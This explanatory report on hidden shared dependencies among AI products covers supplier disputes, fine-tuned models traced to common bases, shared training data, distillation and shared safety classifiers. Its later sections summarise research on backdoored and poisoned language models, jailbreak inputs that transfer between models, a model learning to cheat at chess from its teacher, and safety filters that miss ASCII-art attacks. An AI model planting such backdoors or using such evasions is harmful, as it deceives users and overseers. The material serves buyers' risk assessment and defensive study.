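A model supplier's disputes can affect customers of products built on its models, as happened with Cursor in 2026. In February, SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, along with its Grok models. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November.

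OpenAI had a limited time to cancel its contract with Cursor after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and accused Musk's companies of breaking earlier agreements. Cursor's customers, who had no part in the dispute, had 76 days before the cutoff, the longest notice the contract provided for. OpenAI also decided not to give Cursor any future models in the meantime, so the product could have started to fall behind before the cutoff.

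Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that customers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, at standard prices. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, points out that several of Cursor's most convenient features would not have worked with a customer's own key, because they needed model access routed through Cursor itself.

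The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The renamed product now offers the whole GPT-6 family. The episode is good evidence that a provider can threaten a wrapper's supply at short notice, but it doesn't show how much damage a real cutoff would do.

The purchase also created a shared dependency without any change to the software. An organisation that used Cursor and kept a separate contract for Grok as a backup had two suppliers in July and one in late August. SpaceX also has a reason to favour its own models over its rivals'. When OpenAI gave notice, Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026). Announcing the sale, Cursor (2026) promised customers that SpaceX's computing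 power would bring more capable models at lower cost. If customers switch to those models for the price, they will depend on SpaceX for both the tool and the model.

A government can force a withdrawal that affects many products at once. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to permit all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

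The consequences for a product built on Claude depend on the buyer. If the order covers Claude inside other companies' products, as its wording suggests, an agency with three Claude-based products would have to give up all three or persuade the vendors to change models, while a private company could keep using them. The outcome is less certain for businesses that sell to the Department of War, because a supply-chain designation may affect what they can build into their own products. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A buyer should therefore check for restrictions on its own use of a model as well as for the provider's right to withdraw it.

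Model providers routinely retire old versions. Every wrapper that still calls a retired version must move to another model by the same date, so several products that have behaved predictably for months may change together.

### When a wrapper is safer than a direct contract

A direct contract with a model provider removes one company from the chain, but it can also remove a fallback. In the earlier example, one provider was down for about 44 hours a year, but two with a β of 0.1 were down together for only 4.6. If a wrapper can use either provider and its own systems add nine hours of downtime, its customers have about 14 hours of downtime a year, less than a third of what they would have with one direct contract and no backup. The wrapper has less total downtime than the direct contract unless its own systems are down for more than about 39 hours a year.

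A second model helps only if the switch to it works. If the switch succeeds half the time, the wrapper's customers lose about 33 hours instead of 14. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and the second provider may not accept a sudden surge of requests. A vendor can test for both problems by temporarily switching all its real work to the second model and comparing the quality of the answers. A contract and a working connection with a second provider also help if the first withdraws, since the vendor has already done much of the work of moving.

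An organisation could sign two direct contracts and build its own switch between the providers, but it would then have to maintain and test that switch. A small organisation may do this less well than a vendor whose many customers would notice a failure.

A fallback can also remove a check on errors. Suppose staff check answers from vendor A, which uses GPT and falls back to Claude, against those from vendor B, which always uses Claude. When OpenAI has an outage, both products keep working, but both answers come from Claude. Staff may mistake matching answers for confirmation unless vendor A marks the ones from its fallback model.

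## Tracing fine-tuned models to a common base

When two vendors fine-tune the same published weights, their models can differ in name, price and style but still share much of their knowledge and some of their flaws. The models may run on separate machines, so the connection won't necessarily show up as a joint outage.

### What further training changes

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, often billions of numbers, so that its answers more closely match a new set of examples. It usually keeps the model's structure, such as the number of layers, and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

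Fine-tuning often changes a model only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated lists. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its base. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and only 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

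Further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Harvey's Tenet, for example, far outperformed its base model, Kimi K3, on Harvey's own test. Good results on a vendor's specialist tests are therefore weak evidence that the vendor trained its model from scratch.

Developers can also derive a model by rounding an existing model's weights to save memory (quantisation), adding a small set of extra weights (an adapter) or combining the weights of several models (a merge). A merged model has more than one parent, so it may be related to several competitors' models.

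### How many models descend from a few families

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million of them and drew family trees from the parent models that developers had declared. The tree for one version of IBM's Granite contained 147 models across five generations. Some chains elsewhere ran to nearly 40 generations, so a vendor that truthfully names the model it started from may be naming one that was itself derived from another. The buyer should ask which model the chain started with.

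Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama dominate most counts of derivative models. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. A looser definition may explain the gap. In mid-2025, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counted over 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base, but over 200,000 repositories with a Qwen tag. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) instead measured shares of new derivatives, excluding repackaged copies and models with five or fewer downloads.

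| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives, mid-2025 (Hugging Face) | over 113,000 | 27,000 |
| Derivatives, August 2026 (Constellation Research) | 151,448 | about 32,000 |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 69% | 11% |

If two vendors each chose a family at random in the February proportions, there would be a 49% chance that both chose Qwen or both chose Llama. February may have been unusual, because Alibaba released a new Qwen series that month. Lambert and Brand also describe Qwen's share from May 2025 to March 2026 as "40% or more", with Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10% each. At those shares, the chance that both vendors chose the same family would be 18% or more.

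These percentages are only a rough guide to commercial products, because many Hugging Face models are experiments that nobody sells and many vendors never publish their fine-tunes. Popularity with developers also differs from use. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek and Xiaomi received the largest shares of traffic to open models in January 2026, at 31% and 27%.

Two models from the same series don't necessarily have the same base weights. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, and developers often train different sizes separately, which is why Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as separate families. To establish that two models share a base, the buyer needs the exact name, size and version of each.

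### Declared parents and matching files

The easiest evidence to collect is the developer's own declaration. Hugging Face lets developers name a model's parent, but it doesn't require them to or verify what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier survey in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of those were presumably trained from scratch, so the figure doesn't measure how many developers conceal a parent.

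Documentation also gets shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description is on average about twice as long as its child's. In about 15% of parent-child pairs, the two models had different licences, and the child's was often more permissive. A permissive licence on a vendor's model therefore doesn't rule out a base with stricter terms.

Incomplete records can also mislead an auditor. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) gives the example of a developer who fine-tunes model A into model B and then compresses B into model C. If the developer doesn't label the fine-tuning step, the auditor can see that A and B are connected but not what changed between them.

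A published model normally comes with a configuration file that lists the number and sizes of its layers and the size of its vocabulary. If these details and the tokenizer match those of a known base, the model may descend from it. But OpenLLaMA has the same shape as Llama, although its developers trained it independently. A mismatch doesn't rule out descent either. The developers of SOLAR-10.7B expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool then failed to match it to its parent.

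### A statistical test on the weights

Comparing the models' weights gives much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that tries to reject the null hypothesis that two models' weights are statistically independent. The weights are independent if each model began training from its own set of random numbers.

The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units being arbitrary. Hidden units are the small calculating elements inside each layer, and a typical layer has thousands. If someone swaps units 5 and 900 in a layer, along with their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. When two developers start training from different random numbers, unit 5 in one model has no particular reason to resemble unit 5 in the other. Fine-tuning doesn't reorder the units, so unit 5 in a fine-tuned model still resembles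 unit 5 in its base model.

The test has four steps:

1. For one layer, compare the incoming weights of every hidden unit in the first model with those of every hidden unit in the second, using cosine similarity.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairs follow the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner.
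4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models were independent, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

With five units, if every unit pairs with the one in the same position, every d is zero and r is 1. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 22 and r is −0.1, which could easily happen by chance. A real layer has so many units that even a modest correlation is strong evidence.

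Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the structure of the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values that were effectively zero. When they compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The test even worked on Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training.

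Palmyra-Fin-70B has the same structure as the largest Llama 2 model, but the test found no evidence that they share weights (p = 0.539). It did confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

### What defeats a weight test

A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. The model's answers stay the same, but its units no longer line up with those of the base. Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust version of their test to handle this. In these models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both sets together or the model stops working properly. The robust test pairs the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree.

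This version lacks a mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as valid p-values would be. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced individual blocks of a fine-tune and retrained them from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

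Neither version can tell whether one model was fine-tuned from the other or both were fine-tuned from a common base. Both versions count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because the student learns from the teacher's answers, not its weights. The researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the tests correctly treated them as independent. Such models could still make many of the same mistakes, so a weight test that finds two products' models independent doesn't establish that their errors are independent.

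Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is more convenient because it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes on a laptop. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and gave no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. But 13 models is a small sample. A tool that missed one related model in five would still get all 13 right about 5% of the time.

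A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on that measure, so the result is suspicious, but Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

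For a commercial product, the main obstacle is access to the weights. A vendor may agree to let an auditor compare its private model with the main published base models and report only the result. The auditor must check that the weights the vendor supplies are the ones its product uses.

### When only the answers are available

Comparing answers is less reliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how much models' next-word predictions differed, and found that Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, differed from it more than two independently trained models did. A buyer who used this measure alone would have wrongly judged Code Llama to be independent of Llama 2.

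*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a more rigorous test that doesn't need the suspect model's weights. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training best. The tester therefore checks whether the suspect model shows stronger memorization of a base model's training documents the later they appeared in the base model's training. The test requires the order of that training data, which few developers disclose, and can take a very large number of queries. A model provider is better placed to run it than a buyer, who will usually have to rely on behavioural fingerprints and the vendor's answers.

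### How Composer 2's base came to light

When Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, the announcement didn't mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. VentureBeat reported that a developer who posts as Fynn discovered the link within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that records requests, and the model name in one request included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The discovery depended on an oversight, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly blocked it again.

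A name in a request doesn't prove which model is being used, but Cursor vice president Lee Robinson confirmed the Kimi base within hours. Co-founder Aman Sanger said that leaving it out of the announcement had been a mistake. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

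Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then openly described how the company compared possible bases on coding knowledge and other abilities, chose Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large collection of mostly code, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well. Robinson said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to make Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Those shares measure training effort, so the proportion of Composer 2's behaviour that comes from Kimi could be larger than a quarter. But Cursor's further training was much heavier relative to the base than Llemma's, so a weight test that works on Llemma might not work as well on Composer 2.

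Cursor says its next model, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5. The company says it is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division. An organisation that used both Composer 2.5 and Harvey's Tenet would be buying from two American vendors in different industries, but both models began at Moonshot. Tenet uses Kimi K3, so the buyer would need to find out whether Moonshot built K3 from K2.5's weights or trained it separately.

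### What a descendant inherits

A flaw in a base model can reach every model built on it. Some of the clearest evidence concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular word or phrase. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig planted a backdoor in BERT, an early language model from Google. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data to classify reviews as positive or negative, as a customer unaware of the backdoor might. It remained about as accurate as usual on ordinary reviews, but it labelled nearly every negative review as positive when they added a trigger word.

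Hubinger and colleagues (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024) tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from larger models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers in both experiments planted the backdoors themselves, so the results show that a backdoor can survive further training, but not how often published models contain one.

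Attackers can also download a published base, look for inputs that get past its safety training, and try them on products built from it. Vendors can't notice the attack until that last step. Such inputs sometimes work even on models that don't share weights. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed inputs on two fine-tunes of Llama that worked on most test requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. The experiment didn't compare a base with its own fine-tunes, so it doesn't show how much a shared base adds to the risk.

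The evidence on social bias is more mixed. Steed and colleagues, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), reduced stereotypes in a base model before fine-tuning it for two classification tasks. This did little to reduce discrimination by the finished classifiers, because that discrimination depended more on the fine-tuning data. Whether two vendors' models have similar biases may therefore depend more on whether they used the same fine-tuning data than on whether they share a base model.

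Fine-tuning can also remove the base model's protections. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safety training somewhat. A buyer therefore can't assume a vendor's model is as safe as its base, and should ask for tests of the finished model.

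### What a local copy protects against

Open weights protect vendors well against withdrawal of the base model. Once a vendor has downloaded a copy, the base model's developer can't delete, alter or disable it remotely, and the vendor can keep running it even if the developer goes out of business. An attacker who later replaces the published files can't affect existing copies, but any backdoor already present when a vendor downloaded them remains.

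The drawback is that the developer can't repair those copies either. If someone finds a flaw in the base, each vendor has to notice the warning, then either obtain corrected weights and repeat its fine-tuning or find a way to block the flaw in its product, so two vendors might fix it months apart.

The protection is also weaker if the vendor reaches the open model through a hosting company, as Cursor did. The host can fail or end the contract even though the weights are public. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, which take up roughly a terabyte at one byte each, so a vendor can't move it to an ordinary office server. The buyer should ask whether the vendor holds its own copy of the base and fine-tuned weights and has tested them on another host.

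## Shared training data, teacher models and safety classifiers

Two models from rival companies can have learned from the same documents or the same teacher model, even if they started from different random weights and run in different clouds. The products built on them may also screen requests with the same safety classifier. A buyer's contract seldom mentions these links, and comparing the models' weights won't reveal them.

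### How the same data enters several models

Most large models begin by learning to predict text from the public web, a stage called pretraining. Collecting that text is expensive, so many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, and add sources such as Wikipedia. They filter the text differently, but a popular page has a good chance of being in several companies' training sets. Licensed text can also overlap, because one publisher can sell the same archive to several developers. Reddit, for instance, has licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI.

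After pretraining, developers use smaller datasets to shape how a model behaves. One kind, a preference dataset, contains pairs of answers to the same question, with a label showing which answer someone preferred. Some of these datasets are public and widely used. *TRACE* (2026), which lists the training data of many safety classifiers, includes HH-RLHF, a preference dataset published by Anthropic, under several versions of Meta's Llama Guard and under Google's ShieldGemma. These Meta and Google classifiers were therefore trained partly on a competitor's data.

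Developers also hire labelling firms, whose workers write and grade examples. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have paid Scale AI and similar firms billions of dollars, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. It is disputed whether these firms keep their clients' material separate. A lawsuit reported by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre alleges that one firm, Mercor, trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

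A breach at such a firm can affect several developers at once. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after attackers got into the firm through a tampered open-source library, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating. The main worry was theft of the companies' training methods. Such a theft wouldn't change any model, but an attacker who could alter the labels might do more damage.

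Models from different companies can also share gaps in their training data. Google and Cohere have described removing toxic text from their training data with Perspective, Google's tool for scoring abusive language, or with a related process. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that Perspective wrongly flags African-American English and writing about LGBTQ people unusually often. Models from both companies could therefore be weak on the same kinds of language because the same filter removed it.

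### How little poisoned data it takes

An attacker can plant documents in a common source without breaking into any AI company. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents such an attack would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

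The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra text didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

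This matters to a buyer with two vendors because a larger training set may not dilute poisoned documents. If two developers of very different sizes collected the same 250 poisoned documents, an attacker might be able to disable both models with one phrase, at a time of the attacker's choosing. In the beta-factor model, that would be purely a common-cause failure.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone could do this to a commercial product. The largest model was small by current standards, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past each developer's filters. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched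 the model's language from English to German.

Getting the documents onto the web looks like the easier part. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia, which is far more than 250 documents.

### What a buyer can learn about training data

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which is a good place to start looking for shared data. Technical reports and model cards (short descriptions published with a model) sometimes name the public datasets used. Newer documents aren't always more informative. The *TRACE* table lists HH-RLHF and Meta's own data for the first three generations of Llama Guard, but only "in-house data" for Llama Guard 4.

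A vendor that fine-tuned its own model should be able to name the public datasets and labelling firms it used and explain how it checks new data for tampering. It probably can't do the same for the base model. If two vendors name the same preference dataset or labelling firm, the buyer should record the link and ask how much of each model's fine-tuning data came from that source.

Outsiders cannot establish exactly which web pages two large models were both trained on, or rule out that some of those pages contain poisoned data. It is safer to assume that all large models share a good deal of web text. This overlap rarely helps a buyer choose between vendors, because it applies to almost any pair. Questions about fine-tuning data are more useful because the answers differ between vendors.

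### How distillation works

A developer that wants its model to learn from a stronger one usually goes through four steps:

1. It collects prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers, sometimes with the teacher's written reasoning.
3. It discards poor answers, for example by running the code or asking another model to grade it.
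4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, just as if people had written them.

Soft-label distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave "Paris" a 90% chance of being the next word and "Lyon" 4%, the student trains on both numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a version in which the student generates the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every token. A company can easily use soft-label distillation with a teacher it owns, but outsiders often can't because some providers hide the probabilities from customers.

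The most obvious risk is that student models copy their teacher's errors. If the teacher misstates a tax rule and the third step doesn't catch the mistake, every student of that teacher may learn it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They remove every answer that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" far more often than before. Filtering out words about cats could not have prevented this, because the student's training data contained only numbers.

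In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. A preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation is that when both models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction. The student can therefore pick up traits that aren't mentioned in those outputs.

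Later work found that models can pass on more than pet preferences this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student with the same base model learned only from the teacher's number lists, but answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. Both students had access to the teacher's probabilities. In a third test, the student saw only ordinary written answers on unrelated subjects, and its accuracy at counting letters still rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

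Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. A vendor that writes its own system prompt might therefore suppress an inherited trait without knowing it was there.

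Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found it between models with different starting weights, which the original experiments had not. For each pairing of teacher and student models, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

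| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. These were small models, many with only 160 million weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested larger ones and reports that none of three animal preferences transferred between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

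Preference data may be a more worrying route, because it can pass behaviour between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a test on a public preference dataset. For each pair of answers, the researchers measured how strongly a teacher model favoured the preferred answer, with and without an instruction to behave in a certain way. They selected pairs by how much the instruction changed this preference, then trained five models on the selection. All five became more flattering or more harmful, depending on the instruction, although four were unrelated to the teacher. Someone who curates a popular dataset could in principle bias many companies' models this way just by choosing which pairs to keep.

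For most buyers, the combination to look for is a shared base model and a shared teacher. If two vendors each fine-tune the same Qwen model on the outputs of a third Qwen fine-tune, both could pick up the teacher's hidden traits. If the teacher is Claude and the students come from other model families, the more likely problem is that they copy Claude's ordinary mistakes.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

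It is hard to say how many commercial models were trained on the outputs of a competitor's model, because this practice, called distillation, often breaks the competitor's terms of use. The broadest public claim appears in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but describe these campaigns as malicious and central to how the six companies develop AI.

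If the agencies are right, the links reach many other products. They allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the base of Harvey's legal model, Tenet. If so, a law firm that compared Tenet's answers with Claude's would be checking Tenet against one of its teacher models. The agencies also allege that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models, which include the widely fine-tuned Qwen family.

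Reuters (2026) reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but says none of these disclosures measures how widespread distillation is in China's AI industry.

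Some of the agencies' details are also doubtful. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have included data for later versions, but their list isn't a reliable record of which teacher models DeepSeek used for each of its models.

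The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to anyone they suspect of distilling a model. Student models could then learn deliberate errors, and customers whom a provider wrongly suspects might get worse answers without knowing why.

### Asking about teachers

A buyer can ask a vendor which models and versions generated any of its training data, and whether their providers' terms allowed it. A vendor with permission has little reason to refuse to answer, but one that distilled a competitor's model without permission has a strong reason not to disclose it. A denial is therefore less reliable than a vendor's answers to most other questions.

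Documentation sometimes identifies a model's teacher and base. The name R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, gives both the teacher (DeepSeek's R1) and the base (Meta's Llama). The teacher can matter as much as the base. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked models to flag unsafe content. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items, while the distilled model flagged about 17%. Part of the improvement may have come from letting the distilled model reason before it answered.

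Accidental distillation is almost impossible to trace. People post a lot of AI-written text on the web, so a developer can train on ChatGPT's answers without sending it a prompt.

### Safety classifiers that many products use

Three safety classifiers illustrate how this kind of dependency works:

- Llama Guard is a family of Meta models that label text as safe or unsafe. Companies can download the weights and run them on their own machines.
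- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 categories of harm. It runs on OpenAI's machines, so a product can depend on OpenAI even if another company's model writes its answers.
- Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives a comment a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*.

Some safety classifiers are derived from others. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Aegis-Guard as a fine-tune of Llama Guard, which is itself a fine-tune of Llama 2. Detoxify, a popular open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, released for public competitions. A vendor that switches from Perspective to Detoxify therefore keeps much of Google's definition of toxicity, even though it no longer depends on Google's servers.

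### Shared misses and false alarms

Hu tested classifiers on seven collections of about 200 items each, roughly half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless items and missed about a third of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma missed about half of the harmful items. WildGuard missed 11% but wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless ones. In a separate comparison, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 and 4 rarely raise false alarms but perform worse than other classifiers on mixed tests.

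If two products both use Llama Guard 3 with the same settings, they miss the same harmful text, which is about a third of the total. If one product used WildGuard instead and the two classifiers' errors were independent, only about 4% would get past both. The true figure would be higher, since some inputs are hard for every classifier.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 safety filters from 17 developers. Nineteen of the filters were tested on attacks hidden in ASCII art, in which text is drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters. Seventeen of them detected less than half of these attacks, and the median detection rate was under 12%. Choosing vendors with different classifiers would give little protection against this kind of attack.

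A shared detector can also make both a main product and its backup refuse harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues tested filters on harmless requests written in the style of an attack, such as a cooking question inside an elaborate role-play. Specialised attack detectors typically blocked about half of them, while general models such as GPT and Claude typically blocked about 14%. If a security team's ordinary work resembles an attack, its main product might refuse a request, and a backup with the same detector might refuse it too. This would look like an outage to the team, but neither vendor's status page would show one.

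These rates don't measure how often a whole product fails, because the main model may refuse a harmful request that the classifier missed. They also depend heavily on the test. The best filters caught 93% to 96% of clearly harmful text in Waibl and colleagues' comparison, while Hu included moral judgements and subtle insults that are outside some classifiers' stated scope.

Some blind spots are simple faults that outsiders could have found much earlier with better documentation. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Perspective therefore didn't score abuse after that point for any product that sent it the whole text. Perspective also gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

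A provider can also change a classifier for all its users at once. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic. OpenAI's moderation service has a similar weakness, because customers call it by a name that always points to the latest model.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. It says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

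On 1 January, a product that still calls Perspective will get no score. Depending on how the vendor wrote it, the product may then block every comment, publish every comment or send them all to a human moderator. Discourse, which makes software for online forums, has been contacting affected customers, according to the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*. Users there discuss switching to a general language model such as Google's Gemini Flash, which would restore the service but leave the forum dependent on Google.

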